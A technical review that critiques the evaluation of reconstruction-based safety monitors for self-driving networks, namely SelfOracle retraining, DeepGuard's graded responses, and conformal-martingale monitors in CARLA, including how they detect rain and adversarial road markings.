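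The weight is the frame's own reconstruction loss from before retraining, so badly rebuilt frames count for more. In the bridge example, if the road frames start with a loss of 0.02 and the bridge frames with 0.08, the small improvement to the road now counts for 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.020, and the improvement to the bridge for 0.80 × 0.08, or 0.064. Improving the bridge now counts for over three times as much in training as improving the road.

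Stocco and Tonella call this confidence-driven weighted retraining. They describe adding the stored frames to the training set but also say the method needs no additional images, so it isn't clear which images the weighted training used. They compared it with their earlier method, which copies the false-alarm frames and discards some of the frames the autoencoder rebuilt well. In their example, a drive has 26 false-alarm frames and 2,314 others. Doubling the 26 and keeping half of the rest raises the share of false-alarm frames from 1.1% to 4.3%.

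### False alarms and predicted failures after retraining

Stocco and Tonella trained one DAVE-2 driving network for each of the three tracks. For each track and each version of the monitor, they trained a VAE on a single sunny lap. They collected false alarms during a sunny drive, retrained the VAE for up to 50 more passes through the images, and counted the false alarms again in new sunny drives. To test whether the monitor still predicted failures, they ran the car in rain that increased from the simulator's lightest setting to its heaviest.

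The table gives averages over the three tracks, with the network's uncertainty as the measure of good driving. The top row is SelfOracle's original design. "Rebalancing" is the earlier method of copying and discarding frames.

| Code length and training loss | False-alarm frames before | After rebalancing | After weighting | Failures predicted before | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, pixel error | 156 | 82 | 63 | 66% | 67% |
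| 4, pixel error | 152 | 40 | 27 | 81% | 91% |
| 8, pixel error | 162 | 24 | 14 | 83% | 95% |
| 16, pixel error | 154 | 21 | 16 | 88% | 95% |
| 16, full VAE loss | 149 | 14 | 11 | 73% | 91% |

Using the distance from the road centre gave similar results, and in a few cases no false alarms remained on a track. Weighting removed more false alarms than rebalancing in every row, although with the longest codes the difference was only a few frames.

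Lengthening the code helped more than changing the retraining method. Weighting removed about 60% of the false-alarm frames with a two-number code and about 90% with a 16-number code. The longer code did not lead to more missed failures, which was the expected drawback. But 16 numbers is a very short code for an image of 38,400 values, so the drawback may appear with longer ones. Stocco and Tonella recommend pixel error as the training loss in one place and the full VAE loss in another, and the bottom two rows show why it's hard to choose.

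The fall in false alarms depends on the threshold. The method calls for a new threshold after each retraining, but the evaluation used the old one. If the threshold had been recalculated at the 95th percentile, about one ordinary frame in twenty would again have exceeded it. The table therefore shows that losses on ordinary frames fell, but not what the false alarm rate would be under the full method. The area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, rose from 0.73 to 0.91 for the version in the bottom row.

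Some of that improvement may come from training for longer. Stocco and Tonella did not include a VAE given the same extra training without the weighting, so they can't tell how much each contributed.

The rise in predicted failures is harder to explain. Retraining on false alarms should make a monitor raise fewer alarms, and at a fixed threshold it would then normally miss more failures. The figures before and after retraining may come from different sets of failures, so differences between the drives could account for part of the rise. On the Jungle track, every result after retraining is a multiple of 4%, which fits 25 failures. The results before retraining include 27%, 59% and 77%, which are impossible with 25 failures but fit 22.

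Stocco and Tonella also report 90% precision for the retrained monitor in the bottom row, against 28% for SelfOracle's VAE in the original study, but the two figures measure different things. In the rain, Stocco and Tonella scored only the stretches before failures, and they counted false alarms only in sunny drives. Their figure therefore excludes alarms raised while the car was handling rain safely, which were SelfOracle's most common error.

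### Warning time

The failure rates above are for a warning period of three seconds. Stocco and Tonella tested periods from one to five seconds and found no major difference between one and three, but the monitor predicted fewer failures when the period exceeded four seconds. Stocco and colleagues had earlier found almost no decline up to six seconds, in weather whose intensity rose and fell smoothly. The newer result may be more realistic, though it covers only one kind of weather.

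Stocco and Tonella's published results do not show whether retraining shortened the warning. That would require results for several periods both before and after retraining, but they report only those for three seconds, which they consider enough to anticipate most failures at 30 miles an hour.

### Learning to accept dangerous conditions

A car can be centred in its lane shortly before it crashes. Suppose heavy rain sets off the alarm five seconds before the car leaves the road, while the car is still centred and the network's confidence is still high. The alarm is correct, but the program would store the frame as a likely false alarm. After retraining, the monitor might no longer react to heavy rain.

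Stocco and Tonella recognise a version of this danger, warning that if the car behaves reasonably in conditions that should count as abnormal, the retrained monitor may become less sensitive to similar conditions. They say this did not happen in their experiments, because the monitor detected most failures both before and after retraining.

Those experiments could hardly have revealed the problem, because the retraining frames came from sunny drives and the failures happened in rain. The new frames could not have trained the autoencoder to reconstruct rain. The sunny drives also contained no failures, so every alarm in them was false. The two measures of good driving correctly recognised about nine in ten of those alarms as false, but this rate doesn't measure how often they would mistake a real warning for a false one.

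In an earlier experiment, reported in *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, Stocco and Tonella (2020) retrained SelfOracle's VAE on frames from light rain on the Lake track, with the car limited to 15 miles an hour. The number of false-alarm frames fell from 143 to 13. Only two failures occurred, and the monitor detected both before and after retraining. That is too few to rule out a loss of sensitivity, since a monitor that detects only half of all failures would still catch both one time in four.

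The program could remove some of the risk by storing a frame only after the car had driven safely for another ten seconds, so that no frame from just before a crash would enter the training set. The monitor could still adapt to conditions that worsen gradually. It could learn to accept light rain because the car drives safely in it, then slightly heavier rain for the same reason, until it accepted rain in which the car sometimes crashes.

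Retraining can also make a network worse at what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The autoencoder could then raise false alarms on ordinary frames it once rebuilt well. Weighting should limit this because it keeps those frames in training with a low weight, while rebalancing discards some of them.

To measure forgetting, Stocco and Tonella calculated how much retraining changed the losses of frames that had been below the threshold. For the 16-number VAE trained on pixel error, the average change was 39 with weighting and 44 with rebalancing, compared with thresholds of 253 to 326. Weighting caused the smaller average change for every version of the monitor, although not on every track. The measure ignores the direction of the change, so it counts a frame as forgotten even if the autoencoder rebuilds it better after retraining.

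They also suggest keeping an archive of older frames, so that the monitor doesn't adapt only to the most recent driving. An archive of ordinary frames doesn't prevent the monitor from learning to treat dangerous conditions as normal. To guard against that, engineers would need to keep recordings of known failures and check that each retrained monitor still raises an alarm before those failures.

### DeepGuard's graded responses

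Hussain and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 120,624 images from sunny drives on the three Udacity tracks. They compared a VAE, a deep autoencoder and a denoising autoencoder, which learns to recover a clean image from one with added noise. They smoothed the losses and set the alarm threshold much as in SelfOracle, allowing 5% of nominal frames to exceed it. They also used the same three driving networks and the same kinds of weather and light.

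DeepGuard's response to an alarm depends on the size of the loss:

| Reconstruction loss | Response |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.059 | Let the car continue, and warn the driver of a lane departure if the loss passes 0.055 |
| 0.059 to 0.069 | Reduce speed as well |
| 0.069 or more | Brake to a stop and hand control to the driver |

Hussain and colleagues chose these limits by watching the simulator. At a loss of about 0.05 the car began to stray from the centre of its lane, and most collisions happened above 0.069.

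DeepGuard's limits are close together, given how much losses vary for other reasons. In the SelfOracle fit from the original study, losses in ordinary sunny driving had a standard deviation of 0.010, about the width of one of these bands. Losses also differ between tracks. When Stocco and Tonella trained the same kind of VAE on each track, the threshold was 29% higher for Jungle than for Mountain. By comparison, DeepGuard brakes at a loss only 38% above the level that first sets off the alarm. With one set of limits for every track, the car may brake too readily on some roads and too late on others.

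### How many failures DeepGuard predicted

The VAE predicted the most failures with all three driving networks. The SelfOracle figures in the table are those of its own VAE.

| Driving network | Failures predicted by DeepGuard | Failures predicted by SelfOracle | Safe windows with a DeepGuard alarm | Predicted failures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 94% | 81% | 9% | 91% |
| DAVE-2 | 84% | 76% | 15% | 88% |
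| Epoch | 80% | 76% | 13% | 89% |
| All three | 84% | 77% | 12% | 89% |

Hussain and colleagues compare DeepGuard's result for Chauffeur alone, which they round down to 93%, with SelfOracle's 77% for all three networks together. The bottom row gives a fairer comparison, 84% for DeepGuard against 77% for SelfOracle, both with a 12% false positive rate.

Even this difference may not come from a better monitor. The SelfOracle counts are identical to those Stocco and colleagues published, so Hussain and colleagues appear to have copied them instead of running SelfOracle on their own drives. They had trained their own copies of the driving networks on different images, and those cars failed in different places.

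The two studies may also have counted late alarms differently. SelfOracle gets no credit for an alarm in the reaction period, which is roughly the last four seconds before a crash. Hussain and colleagues reject this fixed period and say that DeepGuard responds as soon as it detects a problem. If they counted alarms in those last four seconds as correct, DeepGuard had an easier test. A shorter period would be reasonable because an automatic brake needs less warning than a person, but they don't report how long before each failure the alarm came.

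They also criticise SelfOracle for starting its "healing" only after a crash. They seem to have misread the original study, in which the healing period is only a stretch of recording excluded from the evaluation. SelfOracle has no recovery system of its own.

DeepGuard's VAE raised 511 correct alarms and 963 false ones, so about two in three were false. False alarms matter more here than for SelfOracle because each one could slow or stop the car. Hussain and colleagues define a false alarm as one raised in normal, sunny driving, but they measured the rate in drives with added weather. They also recorded 120,024 images in familiar conditions, partly to measure how often the monitor raised false alarms there, but do not report that rate.

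### How many failures it prevented

Hussain and colleagues report that DeepGuard's responses prevented 89% of predicted failures. They give this as the overall figure in their abstract, but in their table it is the average of the three autoencoders on Chauffeur, and the average for DAVE-2 and Epoch is 87%. These percentages exclude failures that the monitor missed. If they apply to the counts of predicted failures, DeepGuard with its VAE prevented about 85% of all failures with Chauffeur, 74% with DAVE-2 and 71% with Epoch, or about three quarters overall.

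An intervention prevents a failure only if the failure would have happened without it. If the car brakes in fog and stays on the road, it might have left the road at the next bend without braking, or driven on safely. Hussain and colleagues do not explain how they told these cases apart.

DeepGuard's mildest response, used when the loss is just above 0.05, is to let the car continue in the hope that the odd scene will soon pass. Hussain and colleagues credit this "self-healing" with controlling some minor problems, although nothing slowed the car or changed its steering. An alarm followed by safe driving was a false alarm in the SelfOracle study, but here it could count as a failure that the monitor predicted and prevented.

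They also do not report how often each response was used, or how far and how fast the cars drove. These figures matter because a monitor that stopped the car whenever it rained would prevent nearly every crash in the rain but would also keep the car from reaching its destination.

### Recorded frames and live responses

SelfOracle's evaluation was offline. The monitor scored finished recordings, so its alarms could not prevent a crash. Working offline lets researchers try any number of thresholds on the same recordings and see whether each alarm came before a failure.

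In a closed-loop test, the alarm changes how the car drives. Slowing the car changes the images its camera records, which changes the reconstruction losses and perhaps the alarms. The car may also reach a bend after the rain has eased. Such a test can show whether the car crashes less often with the monitor switched on.

A monitor can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose a monitor recognises every crash 0.2 seconds ahead and never raises a false alarm. It would score perfectly on recordings if the scoring didn't require a reaction period, but at 30 miles an hour the car travels less than three metres in 0.2 seconds, so the brakes could do almost nothing. A monitor whose alarm is always on would have very poor precision on the recordings, but it would prevent most crashes if the alarm slowed the car to walking pace.

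Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, describe a way to find out which crashes a monitor prevents. Their monitor uses distances from a laser scanner rather than reconstruction loss, but the method would work for either. They let the driving network drive alone until it crashed or reached its destination, and recorded the starting conditions and every action. They then replayed the same drive with the monitor running. The monitor could raise alarms throughout but could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash.

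Because the car repeats its earlier actions until those two seconds begin, it always reaches the same dangerous situation. If the monitor then brakes and the car doesn't crash, the monitor has prevented a crash that happened without it. Terrosi and colleagues call the share of crashes prevented in this way the monitor's coverage. They let the monitor brake only once the two seconds begin because an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard.

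The drawback of this control is that false alarms can't affect the drive, whereas in real traffic a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. The two-second limit also leaves out any benefit of responding early, such as by slowing down when fog begins.

Testing DeepGuard's gradual responses would therefore require a different experiment. Each car would drive the same tracks in the same weather many times, with the monitor on and with it off, to compare failures per mile. In a third set of drives, the car should slow down by the same amount on average, but at times unrelated to the reconstruction loss. If those drives had as few failures as the ones with DeepGuard, lower speed alone would explain the benefit.

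Even a well-measured result would apply only to the driving network tested. Terrosi and colleagues found that further training of the driving network could make the monitor less effective, because a growing share of the remaining failures were of a kind it couldn't handle. They also found that a driving network could become safer on its own while the car with its monitor became less safe. The share of failures DeepGuard predicted also varied by driving network, from 80% with Epoch to 94% with Chauffeur. Engineers who retrain either the monitor or the driving network would therefore have to test the two together again.

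## Emergency braking in CARLA with a VAE and a calibrated test

SelfOracle and DeepGuard smooth the reconstruction loss and compare it with a threshold. Cai and Koutsoukos apply a statistical test to the loss before raising an alarm, which they say gives the monitor a well-calibrated false alarm rate. They tested the monitor in CARLA on a car that has to brake behind a stationary vehicle while the rain gets heavier.

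### A car that misjudges distance in the rain

In this car, a neural network uses the camera image to estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle. A separate controller, trained by trial and error in the simulator, sets how hard the car brakes based on that distance and the car's speed. The car starts about 100 metres from the stationary vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h and should stop between 1 and 3 metres behind it. The camera takes 20 images a second.

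CARLA's precipitation setting runs from 0 to 100. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the distance network on 8,160 images with settings from 0 to 20, and its average error on test images from the same range was 0.56 metres. The setting changes only the camera images, not how slippery the road is, so if the car brakes safely in light rain and crashes in heavy rain, the distance network is the likely cause.

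Cai and Koutsoukos trained the VAE on the same 8,160 images. Its latent code has 1,024 numbers, compared with two in SelfOracle. They then collected another 2,040 images, which they call the calibration set, in the same conditions.

### From reconstruction error to p-value

The monitor first reconstructs each calibration image and stores the error. When a new image arrives, it calculates the share of calibration images with an error at least as large. This share is the conformal p-value. With $n$ calibration errors $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$ and a new error $\alpha$,

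$$p = \frac{\text{number of } \alpha_i \ge \alpha}{n}$$

If 1,020 of the 2,040 calibration images have a larger error than the new one, $p$ is 0.5 and the image looks ordinary. If only 20 do, $p$ is about 0.01.

A p-value depends only on the order of the errors, so engineers don't have to assume a curve such as SelfOracle's Gamma distribution. But it doesn't show how far an image's error exceeds the largest calibration error. Slightly heavier rain and a complete whiteout could both get a p-value of 0. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022), which describes a later monitor, adds 1 to both the count and $n$. With 2,040 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is then 1/2,041, or about 0.0005. This correction is needed because a p-value of exactly zero would break the next step.

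### Betting on small p-values

For ordinary images the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a single low value is weak evidence that an image is unusual. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore have the monitor draw ten codes per image from the encoder's distribution instead of one, and calculate a reconstruction, an error and a p-value from each. They also tried five and twenty draws.

To combine the p-values they use a martingale, which is the capital of a gambler in a fair game. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes the idea as gambling against the even spread of the p-values. The gambler starts with 1 unit and multiplies it, after each p-value, by

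$$b\,p^{\,b-1}$$

where $b$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how boldly the gambler bets on small p-values. With $b = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged and a p-value of 1 halves it. The average factor over all p-values from 0 to 1 is exactly 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit from ordinary images.

A large capital is therefore evidence that the images are not ordinary. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012), from which Cai and Koutsoukos take their formulas, suggests 20 and 100 as convenient thresholds. If the p-values are valid, the capital has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100.

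Cai and Koutsoukos avoid choosing $b$ by averaging over all its values. For the image at time $t$, the martingale is

$$M_t = \int_0^1 \prod_{k=1}^{10} b\,p_{t,k}^{\,b-1}\,db$$

If all ten p-values are 0.5, $M_t$ is 0.2, so the gambler has lost most of the money. If all ten are 0.01, $M_t$ is about 180 million.

### Adding up the evidence over time

A cumulative sum then checks whether the martingale stays large from one image to the next:

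$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln M_t - \delta)$$

The monitor subtracts a fixed amount $\delta$ at each step so that the sum doesn't grow during ordinary driving. It raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and then usually resets the sum to zero. Cai and Koutsoukos give the formula with $M_t$, but they used its logarithm in the experiments because $M_t$ becomes enormous.

One of their settings uses ten draws, $\delta = 10$ and $\tau = 106$. The table, computed with natural logarithms, shows how the test would respond at this setting if all ten p-values were equal and constant across images.

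| Each p-value | $M_t$ | $\ln M_t$ | Change in the sum per image | Images until the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.6 | Stays at 0 | No alarm |
| 0.1 | 38 | 3.6 | Stays at 0 | No alarm |
| 0.01 | $1.8 \times 10^8$ | 19.0 | +9.0 | 12 (0.6 seconds) |
| 0.0005 | $9 \times 10^{18}$ | 43.6 | +33.6 | 4 (0.2 seconds) |

The bottom row uses the corrected p-value. Without the correction, the p-value would be 0 and the martingale infinite, so a working program needs a lower limit on the p-value. That limit affects how quickly the alarm can go off.

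With $\delta = 10$, an image adds to the sum only if its martingale exceeds about 22,000, which is 220 times the level of 100 that a statistician would normally accept as proof. The monitor needs a threshold this high because its p-values don't meet the conditions of the theory.

### What the calibration guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to a single p-value. If a new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, the chance of a p-value below $\epsilon$ is at most $\epsilon$. Images are exchangeable if they are equally likely to arrive in any order, as when they are drawn at random from one large pile. Strictly, the guarantee holds only for the corrected p-value, though with 2,040 calibration images the difference is tiny.

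The calibrated test's guarantee limits false alarms on ordinary images but does not ensure that the monitor will detect rain. It holds for any score, even a random number assigned to each image, which could not distinguish rain from ordinary conditions. How low the p-values are for rainy images depends entirely on how badly the autoencoder reconstructs them.

Combining ten p-values requires the stronger condition that they are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. In 2020 Cai and Koutsoukos claimed that the ten draws satisfy it, but they withdrew the claim in a longer version of the study, *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (2022). The ten draws all come from the same camera image, so they resemble each other far more than they resemble ten random calibration images.

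This can greatly exaggerate the evidence, because the monitor can in effect count one odd image ten times. By design, about one ordinary image in 100 has a p-value of 0.01 or less. If the ten copies of such an image have nearly the same error, all ten p-values are about 0.01 and the martingale reaches 180 million. If the ten p-values were independent, the martingale would reach that value for at most one image in 180 million.

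In the 2022 results, the martingale values of ordinary and rainy images overlapped by about 32%. Cai and Koutsoukos say that using the martingale without the cumulative sum would cause many false alarms.

Successive video frames cause a similar problem for the cumulative sum, because each looks much like the one before. Cai and Koutsoukos shuffle their recorded images before training, which makes the calibration images exchangeable, but a moving car still receives images in order. If frames were independent, twelve in a row with p-values below 0.01 would almost never occur. In video, a single object that the VAE reconstructs badly can produce them by staying in view for 0.6 seconds.

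One of the paper's ordinary episodes contains such an object, a speed limit sign that comes into view about five seconds into the drive. The VAE fails to reconstruct it accurately, so the p-values drop and the cumulative sum climbs until the car has passed the sign. The sum stayed too low to set off the alarm in that episode, but a longer row of signs might have done so.

So the guarantee doesn't cover the alarm that a driver would hear. How often that alarm is false depends on $\delta$ and $\tau$, which engineers have to set by experiment. Even with better p-values, theory is little help in setting them. *Testing exchangeability with martingale for change-point detection* (2018) points out that the betting factor has no upper limit, which makes it awkward to derive alarm thresholds from the standard inequalities.

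### Two hundred braking episodes

Each test episode began with a precipitation setting between 0 and 10. The rain began to intensify at a random rate after 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and levelled off after 4.5 to 5.5 seconds. The setting stayed within the training range in 108 of the 200 episodes. It exceeded 20 in the other 92, and Cai and Koutsoukos counted these episodes as unfamiliar once the setting passed 20.

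They stopped each simulation at the first alarm and checked whether the setting had passed 20. The table gives the results for the VAE.

| Draws per image | $\delta$ | $\tau$ | False alarms in 108 episodes | Misses in 92 episodes | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 42 | 2 | 0 | 17.9 images (0.90 s) |
| 5 | 5 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 19.8 images (0.99 s) |
| 10 | 6 | 156 | 0 | 0 | 18.7 images (0.93 s) |
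| 10 | 10 | 106 | 0 | 0 | 19.3 images (0.97 s) |
| 20 | 16 | 250 | 2 | 0 | 17.6 images (0.88 s) |
| 20 | 18 | 240 | 0 | 0 | 18.5 images (0.92 s) |

The monitor detected the rain in every unfamiliar episode, within a second on average. The number of draws made little difference, perhaps because extra copies of the same image add little new information.

The gradual increase in rain probably causes much of the delay. If the rain setting rises by 0.3 per image, it is only about 26 when the alarm goes off, 19 images after passing 20. The table of equal p-values above shows that the sum could have reached the threshold in four images if the rain had been clearly unfamiliar from the start. Sudden heavy rain might therefore set off the alarm sooner than it did in this experiment.

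### The time left before a collision

These figures measure detection delay, not how much time the car has left before it reaches the obstacle. In 0.93 seconds at its initial speed of about 27 metres a second, the car travels 25 metres, a quarter of its starting distance from the obstacle.

That is an upper estimate, because the car has usually begun to brake before the rain passes 20. Cai and Koutsoukos describe an ordinary episode in which the car slowed from 26.9 metres a second to a stop in 7.0 seconds, over roughly 96 metres, which is consistent with steady braking. At that rate the car would be doing about 19 metres a second after two seconds, and would cover another 16 metres during an average delay.

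The time left also depends on when the rain passes 20, which can happen from 1.5 to 5.5 seconds into an episode. If it happens at 5.25 seconds, an alarm with an average delay comes at about 6.2 seconds, less than a second before the car would normally have stopped.

The best evidence on warning time comes from one crash that Cai and Koutsoukos use as an illustration. The rain level passed 20 at 2.0 seconds, the error in the estimated distance grew to almost 11 metres, and the car hit the vehicle ahead. Their plot of the episode covers about six seconds, so if the alarm came after the average delay, at about 2.9 seconds, it preceded the collision by roughly three seconds. An automatic brake could slow the car considerably in that time. But Stocco and colleagues reserved more than four seconds for a human to react, so under their rules this alarm would have come too late to count.

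One chosen example isn't enough to establish a typical warning time, and the other episodes have no warning time to measure because the simulation stopped at the alarm. For the same reason, nobody knows how many of the 92 rainy episodes would have ended in a crash, though some probably would not have. In the 2022 article, Cai and Koutsoukos note that the distance error remains very small when the setting is only slightly above 20.

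They could have measured the warning times and counted the crashes by rerunning each episode with the same random choices and the monitor silent.

### Zero false alarms in thirteen minutes

Four of the six VAE settings raised no false alarms in 108 episodes. If the true false-alarm rate were 1% per episode, a run of 108 episodes would still have none about a third of the time. The 95% upper bound on the rate is approximately three divided by the number of episodes, or 2.8% per episode.

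The episodes were also short. If each lasted about seven seconds, all 108 total less than 13 minutes of driving, and 2.8% per episode corresponds to about 14 false alarms an hour. SelfOracle's strict setting produced an estimated 2.4 an hour on sunny tracks. The CARLA result is compatible with rates from well below that to nearly six times as high. Cai and Koutsoukos would need three hours of driving without a false alarm, or about 1,500 episodes, to show with the same confidence that the monitor raises less than one an hour.

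Even the 2.8% is too favourable, because Cai and Koutsoukos appear to have tuned the monitor on the episodes they used to test it. They say they chose $\delta$ and $\tau$ with a simple search for settings that kept the average delay below 25 images. In the 2022 article, the search also limits the number of false alarms. Neither version describes a separate set of episodes for tuning.

A search of this kind can find a threshold that happens to lie just above the highest sum in 108 particular episodes. With five draws, raising $\tau$ from 42 to 49 removed both false alarms and added two images of delay. New episodes would have a different highest sum, so a threshold of 49 might not prevent every false alarm.

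Whether the monitor caught every rainy episode also depended partly on the settings, though the differences were small. For the 2022 article, Cai and Koutsoukos tried further settings, which they tuned to give no false alarms. The monitor missed one of the 92 rainy episodes with five draws, $\delta = 6$ and $\tau = 43$, and it also missed one with one of the twenty-draw settings.

The article also says that engineers could set the monitor from ordinary images alone, and that rainy examples merely improve it. Testing the monitor with settings chosen that way would be more realistic. A fair test would fix $\delta$ and $\tau$ on one set of ordinary episodes and report results on another.

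### A network that doesn't reconstruct the image

Cai and Koutsoukos compared the VAE with a different kind of network, deep support vector data description (SVDD). An autoencoder learns to copy images, and detecting strange ones is a side effect. An SVDD network learns the detection task more directly. It turns each image into a list of numbers, a point in space, and training pulls the points for ordinary images towards a fixed centre $c$. The score for a new image $x$ is its squared distance from the centre:

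$$\alpha = \lVert \phi(x) - c \rVert^2$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the network's output. The designers have to leave certain adjustable constants out of the network, because otherwise it could learn to send every image to the centre and detect nothing.

The SVDD network can't generate several versions of an image, so the monitor combines the p-values of the last 5, 10 or 20 camera images. It raises an alarm when the logarithm of the martingale exceeds a threshold, and doesn't use a cumulative sum. The table compares settings that caused no false alarms or misses. The processing times are medians on a desktop computer with a graphics card.

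| | Images or draws combined | Average detection delay | Processing time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 10 | 18.7 images | 37 ms |
| VAE | 20 | 18.5 images | 75 ms |
| SVDD | 10 | 17.8 images | 2 ms |
| SVDD | 20 | 13.3 images | 2 ms |

With 20 images combined, SVDD raised the alarm about five images, or a quarter of a second, sooner than the VAE. At its initial speed, the car travels 7 metres in that time. SVDD was also less sensitive to the speed limit sign. Both monitors were probably tuned on the test episodes, so the difference in delay needs to be confirmed on new episodes.

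The difference in speed is much clearer. The VAE has to decode every draw separately, so its processing time grows with the number of draws. With 20 draws it takes 75 milliseconds per image on Cai and Koutsoukos's computer, but at 20 images a second a new image arrives every 50 milliseconds. The VAE would therefore have to skip every third image or fall steadily behind, although Cai and Koutsoukos conclude that both monitors can run in real time.

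SVDD's p-values aren't independent either, since they come from successive video frames. If the first of ten nearly identical frames has a p-value of 0.01, the others probably do too, as with the ten copies from the VAE. Cai and Koutsoukos argue that frames within a short window differ mainly by random noise, so their order hardly matters. That would make the frames exchangeable with each other, but not necessarily with the calibration images.

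In the 2022 article, Cai and Koutsoukos measured the correlation between the scores of frames in a window. They chose windows of at least ten frames, for which the average correlation was below 0.1. This average can be low even if the scores of neighbouring frames are strongly correlated.

### Painted lines on the road

In the other CARLA experiment, a network trained to imitate 14 hours of human driving steered, accelerated and braked directly from the camera image. Other researchers had found that black lines painted on the road could make this network steer the car off course. Cai and Koutsoukos tested whether their monitors would detect the lines.

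The VAE and SVDD were trained on 506 images of unmarked roads at noon, in clear and cloudy weather, and another 127 images were used for calibration. The test covered 105 episodes of a right-hand corner, with the lines in different positions and at different angles. The car crashed in 69 episodes, and the monitors raised an alarm in all 105.

| | Car crashed | Car did not crash |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 69 | 36 |
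| No alarm | 0 | 0 |

The result is perfect as a test of detecting unfamiliar images. Every episode contained painted lines, which were absent from the training images, and the monitors detected all of these episodes.

Once the lines are on the road, the detector raises an alarm whether or not the car goes on to crash, so the alarm doesn't help predict crashes. Its true positive and false positive rates are both 100%, and its precision of 66% is just the share of attacks that worked.

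Like SelfOracle, these monitors receive only the camera image. The VAE reconstructs black lines badly at any angle, but the lines mislead the driving network only at some angles. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge this problem and leave open whether a monitor could recognise the dangerous attacks from the images alone.

Cai and Koutsoukos's recordings might give a partial answer. If the cumulative sum rose faster or higher in the 69 crashes than in the 36 other episodes, a higher threshold could remove some of the unnecessary alarms. If the sums looked alike, no threshold would help. They report only whether an alarm occurred, not how long before the crash.

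They also give no false alarm rate for the same corner without painted lines, although the 2022 article shows one uneventful drive. The rate could be high on real roads because the training images amount to about a minute of driving at ten images a second, so a tar repair, skid mark or hard shadow might look as unfamiliar as the painted lines. The random split may also have put neighbouring frames into both the training and calibration sets. The calibration errors would then be unusually small, and ordinary images from a new drive would get p-values that are too low.

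The 36 alarms without a crash would still be useful to a car maker looking for gaps in its training images. Someone deciding whether to stop a car on a motorway would want only the 69 alarms with a crash, and would also want to know when each crash became unavoidable.

The car can also be in danger when the camera images look familiar. Kaur and colleagues simulated a camera that freezes and keeps sending the same ordinary picture. Every image looks like the training data, although the camera no longer shows the road ahead. They found that Cai and Koutsoukos' VAE monitor performed poorly on these recordings because it examines each image on its own. Changing the score, for example by comparing successive images, can help in such cases.

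Lin, Kaur and colleagues (2025) go further in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, arguing that detecting unfamiliar inputs has limited value because such inputs don't necessarily make a system unsafe. They propose predicting violations of a safety rule directly. To separate this task from perception, they assume that the monitor knows the map, the state of the system and the position of every obstacle without error, whereas the car in the braking experiment crashed because it lacked this knowledge.

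## Later CARLA monitors that changed the anomaly score

In Cai and Koutsoukos's braking experiment, a speed limit sign beside the road raised the reconstruction loss although the car was braking normally. Pixel error gives the sign's pixels the same weight as those of the stationary vehicle ahead, but only the vehicle matters for braking. Some later monitors therefore weight each pixel by its influence on the car's distance estimate, some compute the score from the autoencoder's latent code instead of the reconstructed image, and some use movement between frames.

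### Tying the code to the distance

*Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020) merged the braking car's distance network and the monitor's VAE into one network, a VAE for regression. It estimates the distance $c$ and uses that estimate to predict the expected code.

In place of the fixed reference $p(z)$, the penalty on the code uses $p(z|c)$, which changes with the distance, so near and distant vehicles end up in different regions of the code space. The penalty becomes

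$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim q(c|x)}\left[D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|c)\right)\right]$$

where $q(c|x)$ is the network's distance estimate, including its uncertainty. The score is still the plain squared pixel error.

Cai and colleagues tested the monitor on adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to mislead a network. The changes pushed the distance estimate towards 100 metres even when the vehicle was close. The attack should still be detectable, because the false estimate moves the code into the region for distant vehicles. The decoder then draws a distant vehicle, while the camera image still shows a near one.

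The monitor detected the attack in all 100 attacked drives and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary ones. The average detection delay was 1 to 9 frames, depending on the settings, which is at most 0.45 seconds. In one example, the attack began after 1.2 seconds and caused a collision. The car started about 100 metres from the other vehicle and drove at no more than 100 km/h, so it couldn't have hit it before 3.6 seconds. The alarm came less than half a second after the attack began, leaving at least 1.9 seconds of warning. The warning time can't be calculated for the other drives because the simulation again stopped at the alarm.

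None of this shows that tying the code to the distance helped, because Cai and colleagues did not run an ordinary VAE on the attacked images. They leave that comparison to future work and concede that such an attack may not be physically possible.

### Weighting pixels by relevance

Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, kept the combined network and changed the score. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for explaining a network's output. It starts from the distance estimate and works backwards, dividing responsibility for the estimate among the units of each layer until it reaches the pixels. Each pixel then has a relevance $r$, which multiplies its squared error:

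$$\alpha = \frac{1}{HWC}\sum_{h,w,c} r^{h,w}\left(x^{h,w,c} - \hat{x}^{h,w,c}\right)^2$$

In a hypothetical two-pixel image, one pixel shows a sign and has relevance 0.05, and the other shows a vehicle and has relevance 0.95. If the reconstruction is off by 0.5 at the sign and 0.1 at the vehicle, the plain score is 0.13 and the weighted score is 0.011. Swapping the errors leaves the plain score at 0.13 but raises the weighted score to 0.119, about eleven times as high.

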